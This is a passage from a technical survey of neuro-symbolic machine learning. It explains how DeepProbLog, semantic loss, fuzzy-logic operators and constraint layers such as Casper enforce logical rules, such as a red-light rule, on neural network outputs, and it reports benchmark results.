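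2. It rewrites the ground program as a formula. Mary calls exactly when she hears the alarm and there is a burglary or an earthquake.
3. It compiles the formula into a *sentential decision diagram*, in which the alternatives in every "or" exclude each other and the parts of every "and" have no facts in common.
4. It replaces each "or" with addition and each "and" with multiplication. The result is an *arithmetic circuit*, which calculates the answer from the probabilities of the facts.

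The third step prevents double counting. Adding the probabilities of a burglary and an earthquake gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which counts the world with both twice. The compiled version is "a burglary, or no burglary and an earthquake", which gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Multiplying by the 0.5 for hearing the alarm gives 0.14, as before.

None of the first three steps uses the probabilities, so the circuit depends on the question and not on the images. For a sum of 3, with aᵢ and bᵢ as the probabilities that the first and second images show the digit i, it calculates

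P(sum = 3) = a₀b₃ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₃b₀

DeepProbLog compiles one circuit for each of the 19 possible sums and stores it for reuse across all the training pairs. For each new pair, it runs the network and inserts the outputs into the stored circuit for that pair's sum. Manhaeve and colleagues report that, for digit addition, grounding and compilation took 0.01 seconds on average and evaluation took 0.002 seconds. For their largest program, a simplified poker game, the times were 1.3 and 0.05 seconds.

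The circuit also makes gradients quick to compute. Training uses the derivative of the answer with respect to each probability, which measures how much the answer changes when that probability changes. Because the circuit consists of additions and multiplications, the sum and product rules of calculus give these derivatives. DeepProbLog calculates each node's value and derivatives together. In the alarm example, the answer is 0.14, and its derivatives are 0.45 for the earthquake and 0.4 for the burglary. When a probability comes from a network, DeepProbLog passes its derivative to backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights.

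### What the program specifies

A readable program determines everything that happens after perception. To apply the red-light rule in DeepProbLog, a designer can treat the network's "go" as a proposal and write:

```
go :- proposed_go, not red.
```

If "red" has probability 0.8 and the proposal has probability 0.6, the car goes with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. No possible world contains both "red" and "go" if no other rule concludes "go". The hard rule in a Markov logic network lowered the probability of "red" to 0.62, but here it stays at 0.8 because a ProbLog rule only derives its conclusion from its conditions, not the reverse. During training, labels on "go" can still change how the network classifies the colour.

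To exempt ambulances, the designer adds a second line:

```
go :- proposed_go, emergency.
```

If the driver switches on the emergency signal, the probability of going at the same light rises to 0.6, and nobody has to retrain the network. An exception for a police officer waving cars through would be harder to add, because it needs a network that can recognise the gesture. The program also cannot correct the network's mistakes. If the network assigns a probability of only 0.1 to "red" when the light is red, the car goes with probability 0.54 under the original rule.

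Manhaeve and colleagues tested this kind of reuse by putting the digit classifier trained on single-digit sums into a program for adding two-digit numbers. Without further training, the program got 93.4% of the sums right. A system trained on two-digit sums got 95.2%, which they found was not a significant difference. A convolutional network trained on the same two-digit sums reached 60.9%.

Editing the program before training can also help. In another experiment, the researchers replaced a share of the labels with random numbers and added a rule to the program that allowed for random labels, with their share as an unknown probability. With 80% random labels, the edited program got 73.2% of the sums right, against 46.4% for the original program and 8.8% for the convolutional network. It also estimated the share of random labels at 0.803, which an engineer can read in the program and compare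 with what is known about the data.

### When exact calculation takes too long

Compilation moves the hard part to a step that happens once per question, but the problem remains #P-hard, as it is for Markov logic networks. Both the time for that step and the size of the circuit can grow exponentially. *A-NeSI* (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Two digits can add up to 13 in 6 ways, and two two-digit numbers can add up to 135 in 64 ways. Each further digit multiplies the number of options by ten, so a method that lists them must consider about 10¹⁵ for 15-digit numbers.

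Computing time also depends on the task. In *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026) compared DeepProbLog with Scallop, a similar language that allows approximation. On single-digit addition, DeepProbLog trained slightly faster, taking 5.8 milliseconds per example against Scallop's 6.5. When the task was to answer "Is there a red shape above a blue circle?" about images, DeepProbLog took 755 milliseconds and Scallop took 13.

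Some researchers are trying to make exact inference faster. DeepLog (2025), which Sinha and colleagues describe, runs circuits for several kinds of logic on graphics processors. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) applies a logic oracle, a procedure that answers logical questions, to DeepProbLog programs. DeepStochLog instead changes what the probabilities mean, attaching them to the choice between rules at each step of a proof. Its inference is exact under that meaning, and it saves time by storing intermediate results. However, van Krieken and colleagues found that grounding still needs exponential time and memory, and they could not run DeepStochLog on numbers with more than four digits.

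#### Keeping only the best proofs

Scallop attaches a tag to every fact and defines how tags combine when a rule uses several facts. Changing the type of tag switches the same program between ordinary logic, probabilities and probabilities with gradients (*Scallop*, 2023). One type keeps only the k most probable proofs of each conclusion. In the alarm example with k = 1, Scallop would keep the proof that uses the earthquake and drop the one that uses the burglary, so the probability that Mary calls would be 0.10 instead of 0.14.

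Keeping only k proofs loses the most at the start of training. If the network gives every digit a probability of 0.1, the ten pairs that sum to 9 are equally likely. With k = 3, the system keeps three of them, and the training step favours those three even though the other seven are just as likely. Van Krieken and colleagues add that the best proofs are hard to find when the network is uncertain, and that limiting the number of proofs significantly reduces performance.

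#### Learning to estimate the answer

A-NeSI trains a second neural network to estimate the result of weighted model counting. It generates its own training data by drawing random probabilities for the digits, sampling digits from them and running the program to get the sum. The second network learns to predict the sum from the probabilities. The digit classifier then learns by backpropagation through this second network. Calculation time no longer grows exponentially, but any errors in the second network bias the gradients.

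A-NeSI worked well for addition, getting about 76% of sums right with 15-digit numbers. That is slightly more than the 74% expected if every digit were classified with 99% accuracy. On maps from the game *Warcraft*, it found a shortest path in 94.6% of cases on 12 × 12 grids but in only 17.1% on 30 × 30 grids, probably because the second network was too inaccurate. Combining A-NeSI with an unbiased sampling method raised the average on the larger grids to 67.6%, with six of ten runs above 93% and the other four at around 25%.

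#### Compressing the program

In *CTSketch*, Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2025) split a program by hand into smaller ones, store each as a table of inputs and outputs, and compress the tables. To add four digits, CTSketch adds two pairs and then adds the two results. Addition tables compress well because the table for a + b is the sum of two patterns, one that depends only on a and one that depends only on b. Even a table with 4,609 rows and 4,609 columns compresses with almost no error.

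The algorithm makes a larger approximation between steps. In its main form, it calculates only the expected value of each intermediate result and builds a new distribution around it. For the two images in the earlier example, the expected sum is 3.8, so the new distribution peaks at 4, even though the correct probability of 3 is 0.72. The problem shrinks as the digit classifier becomes more certain. Choi and colleagues prove a limit on the error but acknowledge that the proof covers a calculation with full tables, which is not exactly what CTSketch does.

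The table below gives the percentage of correct sums of two numbers. The results for DeepProbLog and DeepStochLog come from van Krieken and colleagues, and the rest from Choi and colleagues.

| System | Calculation used in training | 1 digit | 4 digits | 15 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | exact | 97.2 | timed out | timed out | not tested |
| DeepStochLog | exact, with a different meaning of the probabilities | 97.9 | 92.7 | failed | not tested |
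| Scallop | best proofs only | 96.9 | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| A-NeSI | learned estimate | 97.4 | 92.1 | 76.8 | failed |
| CTSketch | compressed tables | 98.3 | 92.5 | 74.8 | 23.5 |
| Expected if 99% of digits are correct | – | 98.0 | 92.3 | 74.0 | 13.4 |

When the approximate methods finish, they come close to the last row or exceed it, so approximating does little visible harm here. But addition is unusually easy. Even for 1,024 single digits, a programmer could calculate the exact distribution of the total by adding one digit at a time and keeping a probability for each of the 9,217 possible totals. General engines time out because they do not find this shortcut, and CTSketch relies on a person to supply a similar one.

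Choi and colleagues also trained CTSketch on sums of 1,024 single digits, and they report high accuracy on tasks of this size in their abstract. The digit classifier reached 93.7% accuracy, which is impressive given that the only labels were totals. A-NeSI's classifier reached 17.9%. But CTSketch got the total right in only 2.7% of cases, because its classifier still misread about 65 digits per sum on average.

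#### Exact rules at run time

An approximation in training need not weaken the specification. CTSketch uses its compressed tables only in training. The finished system takes the most probable digit for each image and applies the original program. A-NeSI can do the same, or it can use the second network to predict the sum. With the second option, the written program no longer determines the output, and accuracy on 15-digit numbers fell from about 76% to between 55% and 62%.

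Applying the program to the most probable digits still differs slightly from exact inference. If two images each show "1" with probability 0.6 and "2" with probability 0.4, the most probable digits add up to 2, which has probability 0.36, but the most probable sum is 3, with probability 0.48.

#### Discarding unlikely labels

*On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space* (Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a method that reduces the number of combinations before an engine calculates anything. CLIPPER assumes that images with similar internal representations show the same thing. For example, a pair of digits that adds up to 8 has nine possible combinations. If its first image closely resembles the first image of a pair that adds up to 2, that digit must be 0, 1 or 2, which leaves three combinations. CLIPPER discards as many combinations as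 it can while leaving at least one for every training example.

CLIPPER sometimes discards the correct combination. In tests on sums of three digits, it removed about a fifth of the combinations and kept the correct one in 89% to 96% of cases. With only 100 training examples, it raised Scallop's average accuracy at classifying digits from 43% to 60%, although results varied widely between runs. With the full dataset, accuracy was already 99%, so there was almost no room for improvement. With photographs of objects in place of digits, Scallop did slightly worse with CLIPPER on the full dataset. The largest gain was in matching videos to descriptions of the actions in them, where Scallop's accuracy rose from 26% to 75%, but this result comes from a single run.

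## Does training a network on rules make it obey them?

DeepProbLog applies its rules every time it gives an answer. An approach that needs less computation uses the rules only in training, as a penalty in the loss. The penalty often makes violations rarer but cannot rule them out, and in one demanding test it hardly reduced them.

That test was ROAD-R, the driving dataset on which six ordinary networks broke the requirements in about nine out of ten predictions. The requirements permit 4,985,868 of the roughly 2.2 trillion possible sets of labels (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022). Some violations are less alarming than labelling a traffic light both red and green, because a label is merely missing. Two of the requirements demand that a label be present: every detected object must be some kind of agent, and every agent except a traffic light must have a location. A network that returns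 no labels breaks both. The violation rate rose to 99% at the highest threshold, where networks return the fewest labels and so are least likely to return contradictory ones. This suggests that many violations there were missing labels. Still, all six networks labelled some traffic light both red and green.

The researchers then trained the same networks with the requirements added to the loss, using three ways to score a violation and three sizes of penalty. Accuracy usually improved a little, but the number of predictions that broke a requirement did not fall significantly.

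In *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024) measured how much the requirements improve accuracy on ROAD-R. They first had to reduce memory use, because the loss checks every requirement on each of the roughly 67,000 candidate boxes in a frame. They estimated that the standard calculation needs over 100 GiB of memory. Theirs ran in under 25 GiB because it processes only the labels that each requirement mentions. With 20% of the training labels, the requirements raised the detection score from 26.8 to as much as 30.8 out of 100. With all the labels, the best improvement was from 33.4 to 34.4. Rules in the loss therefore seem to help most when labels are scarce.

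### The semantic loss

The *semantic loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rule. The red-light rule holds with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52, as before, so its loss is −ln 0.52 = 0.65.

The loss is zero when the rule is certain to hold and grows without limit as the probability that it holds approaches zero. For larger sets of rules, the calculation is weighted model counting, so it can use the same compiled circuits as DeepProbLog.

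*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* proves that this is the only function, up to a constant factor, that meets a short list of conditions. One condition is that making a rule stricter never lowers its loss, so two rules with the same meaning have the same loss, however a designer writes them. Many alternatives lack this property. If a designer accidentally enters the red-light rule twice, the value from a method that multiplies the scores of separate rules drops from 0.52 to 0.27, while the semantic loss stays at 0.65.

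#### Why training lowers "red" as well

Write r for the probability of "red" and g for the probability of "go". The loss is −ln(1 − rg), and its derivatives are:

- for "red", g / (1 − rg) = 0.6 / 0.52 = 1.15
- for "go", r / (1 − rg) = 0.8 / 0.52 = 1.54

Both derivatives are positive, so training reduces the loss by lowering both probabilities. A network adjusts them through raw scores, which a sigmoid function converts into probabilities. The derivatives with respect to these scores are 0.18 for "red" and 0.37 for "go", so the score for "go" falls twice as fast, because the network is less certain of "go". If it had given "red" 0.6 and "go" 0.8, the score for "red" would have fallen twice as fast. In fog, where the colour is the harder thing to recognise, the rule would mainly teach the network to report fewer red lights.

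Even in the original example, the effect on "red" becomes serious if training continues. The table shows what happens if training adjusts the two scores in small steps on this one image, with no labels:

| "Go" | "Red" | Probability of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

In the last row the rule almost certainly holds, but at a threshold of 0.5 the network no longer reports a red light.

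Labels counteract this. If the image has the label "red", the usual loss pushes the score for "red" up by 0.20, while the rule pushes it down by 0.18 times the weight λ. The score therefore still rises as long as λ is below about 1.08. A better solution is to put the label and the rule into one formula. *Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits* (2026) does this for networks that must respect an ontology, a formal vocabulary with rules about its terms. Its rule term uses the probability that the rule holds and the known labels are correct. For an image labelled "red", that probability is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and training can raise it only by raising the score for "red" or lowering the score for "go". If the image has no label, the probability is 0.52 again and the rule still pushes "red" down. A designer who trusts the colour classifier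 can also block the gradient to "red", so that the rule changes only "go".

#### How much the semantic loss helped

The original 2017 experiments include two tasks in which most possible outputs are invalid. In the first, a network had to mark the edges of a shortest path on a 4 × 4 grid with some edges missing. In the second, it had to predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi from that person's ranking of six others.

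| Task and training | Valid outputs | Completely correct outputs | Correct individual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, ordinary loss | 7.0% | 5.6% | 85.9% |
| Paths, with semantic loss | 69.9% | 28.5% | 83.1% |
| Rankings, ordinary loss | 2.7% | 1.0% | 75.8% |
| Rankings, with semantic loss | 55.3% | 13.6% | 72.4% |

The semantic loss made valid paths ten times as common but slightly reduced the accuracy of individual labels. Even with the loss, 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings were invalid. The researchers deliberately used simple networks that could not learn the tasks from the data alone, so these figures show the effect of the loss but are a poor guide to what a modern network would achieve.

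The semantic loss also made unlabelled data useful. With 100 labelled images of digits, adding the rule "exactly one digit is correct" raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%, because the rule pushed the network to make a definite choice on each unlabelled image. The rule made no real difference when the whole training set was labelled.

### Logic Tensor Networks, DL2 and the choice of operator

Other methods use fuzzy logic, in which statements have degrees of truth. Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced one such method, *Logic Tensor Networks*, in 2016. It represents each object as a list of numbers and each predicate as a function, usually a neural network, that takes such lists and returns a degree of truth. Fuzzy operators for "and", "or" and "not" use these degrees to calculate how true each formula is. Training adjusts the networks to make the whole set of formulas as true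 as possible.

"For every light" becomes a kind of average over the lights in the data. If the red-light rule is completely true at 99 lights and completely false at one, the ordinary mean is 0.99, so the one violation barely lowers the value. A later version of the method can give large violations more influence. For example, subtracting the square root of the mean squared violation from 1 gives 0.90.

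*DL2*, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2019, uses numerical comparisons instead of degrees of truth. A designer could write the red-light rule as "the value for red is at most 0.5, or the value for go is at most 0.5". DL2 replaces each comparison with the amount by which the network misses it, here 0.3 and 0.1. It multiplies these amounts for "or", which gives a loss of 0.03 in this case, and adds them for "and". The loss is zero exactly when the network's outputs satisfy the formula.

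The table compares DL2 with three common fuzzy logics on "not red or not go". The third column gives the size of the derivative for each output, which determines how strongly training lowers that output.

| Method | Value for the rule | Pressure on "red" and "go" | Pressure ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | truth = max(0.2, 0.4) = 0.4 | 0 and 1 | either output reaches 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | truth = min(1, 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.6 | 1 and 1 | the outputs add up to 1 or less |
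| Product | truth = 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52 | 0.6 and 0.8 | either output reaches 0 |
| DL2 | loss = 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.1 and 0.3 | either output reaches 0.5 |

The choice of operator therefore changes what counts as obeying the rule. Under Łukasiewicz logic, "red" at 0.6 and "go" at 0.4 counts as full compliance, although as independent probabilities these values break the rule 24% of the time. The operator also affects which output training corrects. Training with the Gödel operator lowers only the smaller value, which is "go" here but would be "red" if "go" were 0.9.

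Researchers have tried to identify good operators from their mathematical properties. For instance, Emile van Krieken, Erman Acar and Frank van Harmelen studied whether an operator's gradients support both directions of a rule, from "red" to "not go" and from "go" to "not red". A camera system should use only the first, since a moving car is no evidence that the light is green.

In *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) tested whether such properties predict success in practice. They trained a network to recognise German traffic signs under the rule that its total probability for each group of related signs, such as speed limits, had to be either very high or very low.

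| Training | Rule satisfied | Signs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 22% | 57% |
| DL2 | 84% | 32% |
| Gödel | 99% | 35% |
| Łukasiewicz | 75% | 34% |
| Reichenbach (equivalent to product for the red-light rule) | 80% | 28% |
| Yager | 90% | 33% |

The Gödel operator did best on both measures among the methods that used the rule, even though it lacks a property that theorists recommend: raising the truth of either half of an "and" should raise the truth of the whole. Flinkow and colleagues conclude that the best operator depends on the task. The ROAD-R results support this. Gödel gave the largest improvement with 20% of the labels but lowered the score with all of them, while Łukasiewicz improved it in both cases.

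The loss of accuracy is a more serious problem. This rule requires the network to be decisive about groups of signs, and a confident mistake satisfies it as well as a confident correct answer. But 57% accuracy is very low for this dataset, on which good networks have long exceeded 99%, so a better network might lose less. Reports of improved compliance should still always include the change in accuracy.

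### The independence assumption

The value 0.52 assumes that "red" and "go" are independent given the image. Most neuro-symbolic systems make this assumption because it saves so much work. On ROAD-R, a network with independent labels needs 41 probabilities per object, while a full distribution would need one for each of the 2.2 trillion possible sets of labels.

The independence assumption limits which beliefs a network can express. Suppose an image leaves two equally likely possibilities: the light is red and the car stops, or the light is not red and the car goes. The correct belief assigns 0.5 to each and zero to the forbidden world, where the light is red and the car goes. A network with independent outputs can only assign 0.5 to "red" and 0.5 to "go", which gives the forbidden world a probability of 0.25. To bring the loss to zero, the network has to set the probability of "red" or "go"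 to 0, although nothing in the image justifies that certainty.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that this happens in general. With independent outputs, the semantic loss is zero only if the outputs that are certain are enough to make the rule true, whatever the values of the others. They also prove that the best solutions are often cut off from one another. If two digits add up to 1, they are either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, and a network that gradually changes from one answer to the other has to pass through worse values of the loss. A network that starts to learn the wrong answer may therefore get stuck with it.

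#### Is independence really to blame?

Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, argue that the bias comes from leaving out examples that break the rule. They used pairs of handwritten digits to represent a red and a green lamp, with 1 for on and 0 for off, under the rule that the lamps cannot both be on. Each pair was labelled only by whether it obeyed the rule. When the training data included pairs that broke it, two independent networks learned to recognise whether each lamp was on. Without those pairs, they classified every lamp as off. A single network with one output for each of the four combinations of lamp states did worse than the independent networks, even when trained on examples of both kinds. It assigned most of the probability to the same permitted combination for every permitted pair.

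The experiment shows that examples of violations can remove the bias, but these examples are unusually informative. The rule is broken only when both lamps are on, so each violation reveals the state of both. A designer who adds the red-light rule to a loss normally wants every image to satisfy it and has no examples of violations. Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires also point out that the rule often only supplements the usual loss on labelled data. On an unlabelled image, however, the rule is still the only guidance.

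*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a network receives two digits, each 0 or 1, and a label for whether they differ. Swapping 0 and 1 everywhere leaves the labels unchanged, so the labels can't show which digit is which. All 20 networks that treated the digits as independent learned to predict the label, but 11 of them had 0 and 1 swapped and were highly confident about it. A network that could assign a separate probability to each pair of digits learned to give 0.5 to each of the two possible readings. It needed a special loss that rewards spreading probability evenly over the pairs consistent with the label, because with the usual loss such networks also tend towards unjustified certainty. The independence assumption is therefore one cause of overconfidence, but removing it is not enough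 to prevent the problem.

Researchers disagree less about programming languages. DeepProbLog can express dependence between "red" and "go" if the designer adds a hidden fact that influences both. Van Krieken and colleagues accept this, but note that the programs in standard tests do not include such facts. As Marra and colleagues put it in 2026, independence is a modelling choice, and results about its limits apply wherever a designer makes that choice.

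#### Neurosymbolic diffusion models

A network can avoid the assumption without listing every world by filling in its answer gradually. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with every concept hidden. At each step, the network predicts the hidden concepts from the image and the concepts already revealed, and the method reveals some of them. For the ambiguous image, it might first reveal "red" as true with probability 0.5. The network then gives "go" a probability of 0 if "red" is true and 1 if it is false. Over many runs, the two allowed combinations appear equally often and the forbidden one never appears.

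The concepts are still independent within a single step, so the method can reuse existing techniques for calculating with rules. For the same reason, revealing "red" and "go" in the same step would bring back the forbidden combination. The training loss includes a term that rewards the model for covering all the concepts that fit the label. Van Krieken and colleagues report the best accuracy among comparable neuro-symbolic methods on several tasks, including path planning from images and rule-based driving. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), the method's confidence matches its accuracy at least as well as an earlier method's does, and it recognises concepts at least as accurately on data unlike the training data. The earlier method trains several independent networks and combines their answers.

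### What a low loss guarantees

Suppose training reduces the average semantic loss to 0.01. Whenever the network gives both "red" and "go" a probability above 0.5, the loss on that image is at least −ln 0.75 ≈ 0.29. At most 3.5% of the training images can therefore produce both labels without raising the average above 0.01. This guarantee covers only the images used to calculate the average.

For new images, the designer has to rely on testing. If 3,000 independently chosen test images produce no violation, the violation rate on images from the same source is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The test cannot identify which image will cause the next violation, and it provides little evidence about the rate in a city with different traffic lights. Consecutive video frames also provide much less evidence than the same number of independent images, because they are so similar.

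The training data can conflict with the rule. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) observe that networks trained in this way often do not encode the rules exactly, and that training produces a compromise when rules and data disagree. Suppose again that drivers in the data went at 5 of 100 red lights, and that the network can identify the colour but has no other information that distinguishes those 5 cases from the rest. The combined loss is lowest when the probability of going at a red light is 0.05 / (1 + λ). This is 2.5% for λ = 1 and 0.45% for λ = 10, and no finite λ makes it zero. D'Avila Garcez and Odense regard the compromise as an advantage because the rules may contain errors. For a safety rule, the designer would do better to correct or remove the examples that break it.

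Training can also include a search for violations that the data does not contain. Following DL2, Flinkow and colleagues searched for small changes to each training image that would make the network break the rule, and then trained it on the changed images. This makes the network harder to mislead, but the search may miss the worst change. *Certified training*, which they plan to try next, instead calculates an upper limit on the violation that any change up to a given size could cause. Even this limit covers only changes to particular images, because nobody has a formal description of all the images that a car's camera might record.

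## Can a network be built so that its outputs cannot break a rule?

For many kinds of rules, yes, if the designer adds a constraint layer. The guarantee is:

for every input, the output assignment satisfies the rules

The *output assignment* is the list of definite values that the system reads from the network's numbers, such as "red, do not go". A constraint layer guarantees that this assignment satisfies the rules, even for new images, because the layer's arithmetic enforces them whatever numbers the network produces. A low loss does not guarantee this for new images. The layer's guarantee is possible only if the rules do not contradict one another.

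### Clamping

The simplest constraint layers raise or lower an output until it no longer conflicts with the others. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, did this for rules such as "every shark is a fish". If the network gives "shark" 0.3 and "fish" 0.1, their system, C-HMCNN, keeps "shark" at 0.3 and raises "fish" to max(0.1, 0.3) = 0.3. In a larger hierarchy, each label gets the highest of its own score and the scores of all the labels below it. Because "fish" never scores lower than "shark", no single threshold can predict "shark" without also predicting "fish".

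C-HMCNN only raises scores, so it could apply the red-light rule only if the network had a separate output for "do not go". CCN+, a later system from the same group, accepts any requirement in propositional logic, as Sinha and colleagues note. It keeps each output within an interval that depends on the others. For the red-light rule, "go" can be at most 1 minus the value for "red":

go = min(0.6, 1 − 0.8) = 0.2

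The value for "red" stays at 0.8. If "red" is above 0.5, "go" must now be below 0.5, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 cannot return both. With a threshold of 0.1, it could still return both, because 0.8 and 0.2 are both above 0.1. The guarantee for this rule therefore depends on the threshold, unlike the guarantee for sharks and fish.

The result also depends on which output the layer changes. If it kept "go" at 0.6 and clamped "red" to 0.4 instead, the system would report no red light and drive on, while still satisfying the rule.

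A clamping layer can cause training to raise the score of a wrong label. Suppose the image shows a trout, and the network again gives "shark" 0.3 and "fish" 0.1. The layer's output for "fish" is 0.3, which comes entirely from the score for "shark". Raising "fish" reduces the ordinary loss more than raising "shark" increases it, so training raises the score for "shark". With ten correct labels above "shark" in the hierarchy, this would continue until "shark" reached 0.91. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz changed the loss so that "fish" can take its score from a lower label only when that label is correct for the image. Training then lowers "shark" and raises "fish". In a test with nine overlapping classes, the new loss improved the average score from 0.938 to 0.974.

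### Conditioning

Another type of layer works on whole possible worlds. It deletes the worlds that break a rule and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. For the red-light rule, the permitted worlds have a total probability of 0.52:

| World | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| red, go | 0.48 | 0 |
| red, stop | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| not red, go | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| not red, stop | 0.08 | 0.15 |

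The probability of "go" falls from 0.6 to 0.23. The probability of "red" also falls, from 0.8 to 0.62, as it did with a hard rule in a Markov logic network. This happens because the calculation treats the network's original probability for "go" as evidence that the light is not red.

This can change the decision. If the network gives "go" a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.6, conditioning reduces "red" to 0.17 and leaves "go" at 0.79. The most probable permitted world is now "not red, go", so the car drives through a light to which the camera network gave an 80% probability of being red. Clamping would have reduced "go" to 0.2. A designer using conditioning for a safety rule should decide the colour first and condition only the action on it.

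In *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) turned conditioning into a layer that can be added to any network. The layer multiplies two circuits, one for the network's probability distribution and one for the rules, and rescales the product. The first circuit can represent dependence between outputs, so the network can learn that "go" is unlikely when "red" is likely, which makes the problem above less severe. They report that every output obeyed the rules and that accuracy was better than with competing methods on hierarchical labels, path-finding and preference rankings. Training with the semantic loss had left many outputs invalid on similar path and ranking tasks.

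To keep the guarantee, the system must choose a whole world instead of applying a threshold to each label. Suppose exactly one of red, amber and green must be true, and their probabilities after conditioning are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 would return no colour, which breaks the rule.

### Separate regions and numerical rules

MultiplexNet divides the permitted outputs into regions and combines outputs that each lie inside one region. The red-light rule has two regions, "not red" and "not go". The network gives each region a weight, and its output obeys the rule whichever region it uses. But the number of regions can grow quickly. Ten lights with two options each give 1,024 combinations if a designer lists them all.

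*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) describes a software package that adds constraint layers to existing networks. The designer writes a text file with one requirement per line, either a clause or a linear inequality. Although the layers are called "shield layers", they correct a network's outputs and do not monitor an agent's actions as a shield does. The designer can train the network with the layer or, if retraining isn't possible, add the layer to a finished network.

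Inequalities suit rules about quantities, such as "a patient's ten-year risk of diabetes is at least as high as the five-year risk". If a network predicts 12% for five years and 9% for ten, a layer can raise the ten-year figure to 12%. The result is consistent, but the five-year prediction may have been the wrong one. Conditioning also works for numbers. The layer starts from a probability distribution over all values, removes everything outside the permitted region and rescales the rest, which requires an integral instead of a sum. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) presents such a layer.

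Stoian and colleagues report that networks trained with these layers also became slightly more accurate:

| Task | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting gene functions | 0.225 | 0.241 |
| Labelling driving videos (ROAD-R) | 0.288 | 0.303 |
| Generating realistic data tables | 0.430 | 0.458 |

The paper's description of these improvements as major somewhat overstates them. The result on ROAD-R is more important. Penalties in the loss had hardly reduced the number of violations there, but with the layer, every prediction satisfies all 243 requirements.

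### Casper: one variable at a time

Exact layers become slow with many outputs or rules. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a layer that keeps the guarantee on much larger problems. The layer works with variables that take one of several values, such as an action that can be "stop", "slow down" or "go". It does most of the logical work once, before the network runs, and then corrects the variables in an order that the designer chooses.

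#### Correcting one variable

If the network's most probable value is permitted, Casper changes nothing. Otherwise it takes the most probable permitted value, averages its probability with all those at least as high, and adds a tiny margin to put the permitted value just above the others.

At a red light, only "stop" is permitted. Suppose the network scores "stop" at 0.4 and "go" at 0.6. The average is 0.5, and setting the scores 0.01 apart around it gives 0.505 for "stop" and 0.495 for "go". The car stops, but the new scores no longer reflect how strongly the network preferred "go".

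This average is a shortcut for what Konathala and colleagues wanted, the smallest possible change measured by squared distance, and it sometimes changes more than necessary. Suppose "stop" has 0.1, "slow down" 0.3 and "go" 0.6, and only "stop" is permitted. The smallest change, ignoring the margin, raises "stop" to 0.35, lowers "go" to 0.35 and leaves "slow down" at 0.3. The shortcut sets all three to 0.33. Konathala and colleagues prove that both methods always select the same value, so the shortcut does not affect the guarantee. The shortcut is also much faster. When they trained networks to add 256 digits, one pass through the data took 62 seconds with the shortcut and 815 seconds with a general-purpose solver.

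The table compares the three kinds of layer on the red-light rule. "Red" starts at 0.8 in both cases, and clamping and Casper settle the colour first.

| Layer | If "go" starts at 0.6 | If "go" starts at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping | red 0.8, go 0.2 | red 0.8, go 0.2 |
| Conditioning | red 0.62, go 0.23 | red 0.17, go 0.79 |
| Casper | red 0.8, go just below 0.5 | red 0.8, go just below 0.5 |

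#### Avoiding dead ends

With several variables, an early choice can leave no permitted value for a later one. Suppose that a designer adds the rule "if there is a siren behind you, go". The two rules are:

1. the light is not red, or the action is "stop"
2. the siren is off, or the action is "go"

If Casper settled on a red light and then on a siren, no action would satisfy both rules. To prevent this, it prepares the rules in advance with *signed resolution*, a standard method for deriving new rules from old ones. Rule 1 may require "stop" and rule 2 may require "go", and no action is both. At least one of the rules must therefore be true for another reason, which gives a third rule:

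3. the light is not red, or the siren is off

Casper starts this preparation with the last variable. It looks for combinations of rules that could leave that variable without a permitted value, and adds a rule about the earlier variables to exclude each combination. It then repeats this for each preceding variable, back to the first. When the network runs, each variable it reaches has at least one permitted value.

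The example also shows that an output can satisfy the rules and still contradict what the network detected. If the network detects a red light and then a siren, rule 3 makes Casper output that the siren is off, however certain the network was, and the car stops. If the designer puts the siren first, Casper outputs that the light is not red, and the car goes. The rules are at fault because they do not allow for a siren at a red light, and the designer should correct them.

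#### The cost of preparation

The time this preparation takes depends on how closely the rules connect the variables. The *conflict width*, w, is the largest number of earlier variables that any one variable is connected to, including connections through derived rules. With n variables, r rules and at most k values per variable, the time grows at most in proportion to

(r + n) × k^(w+1)

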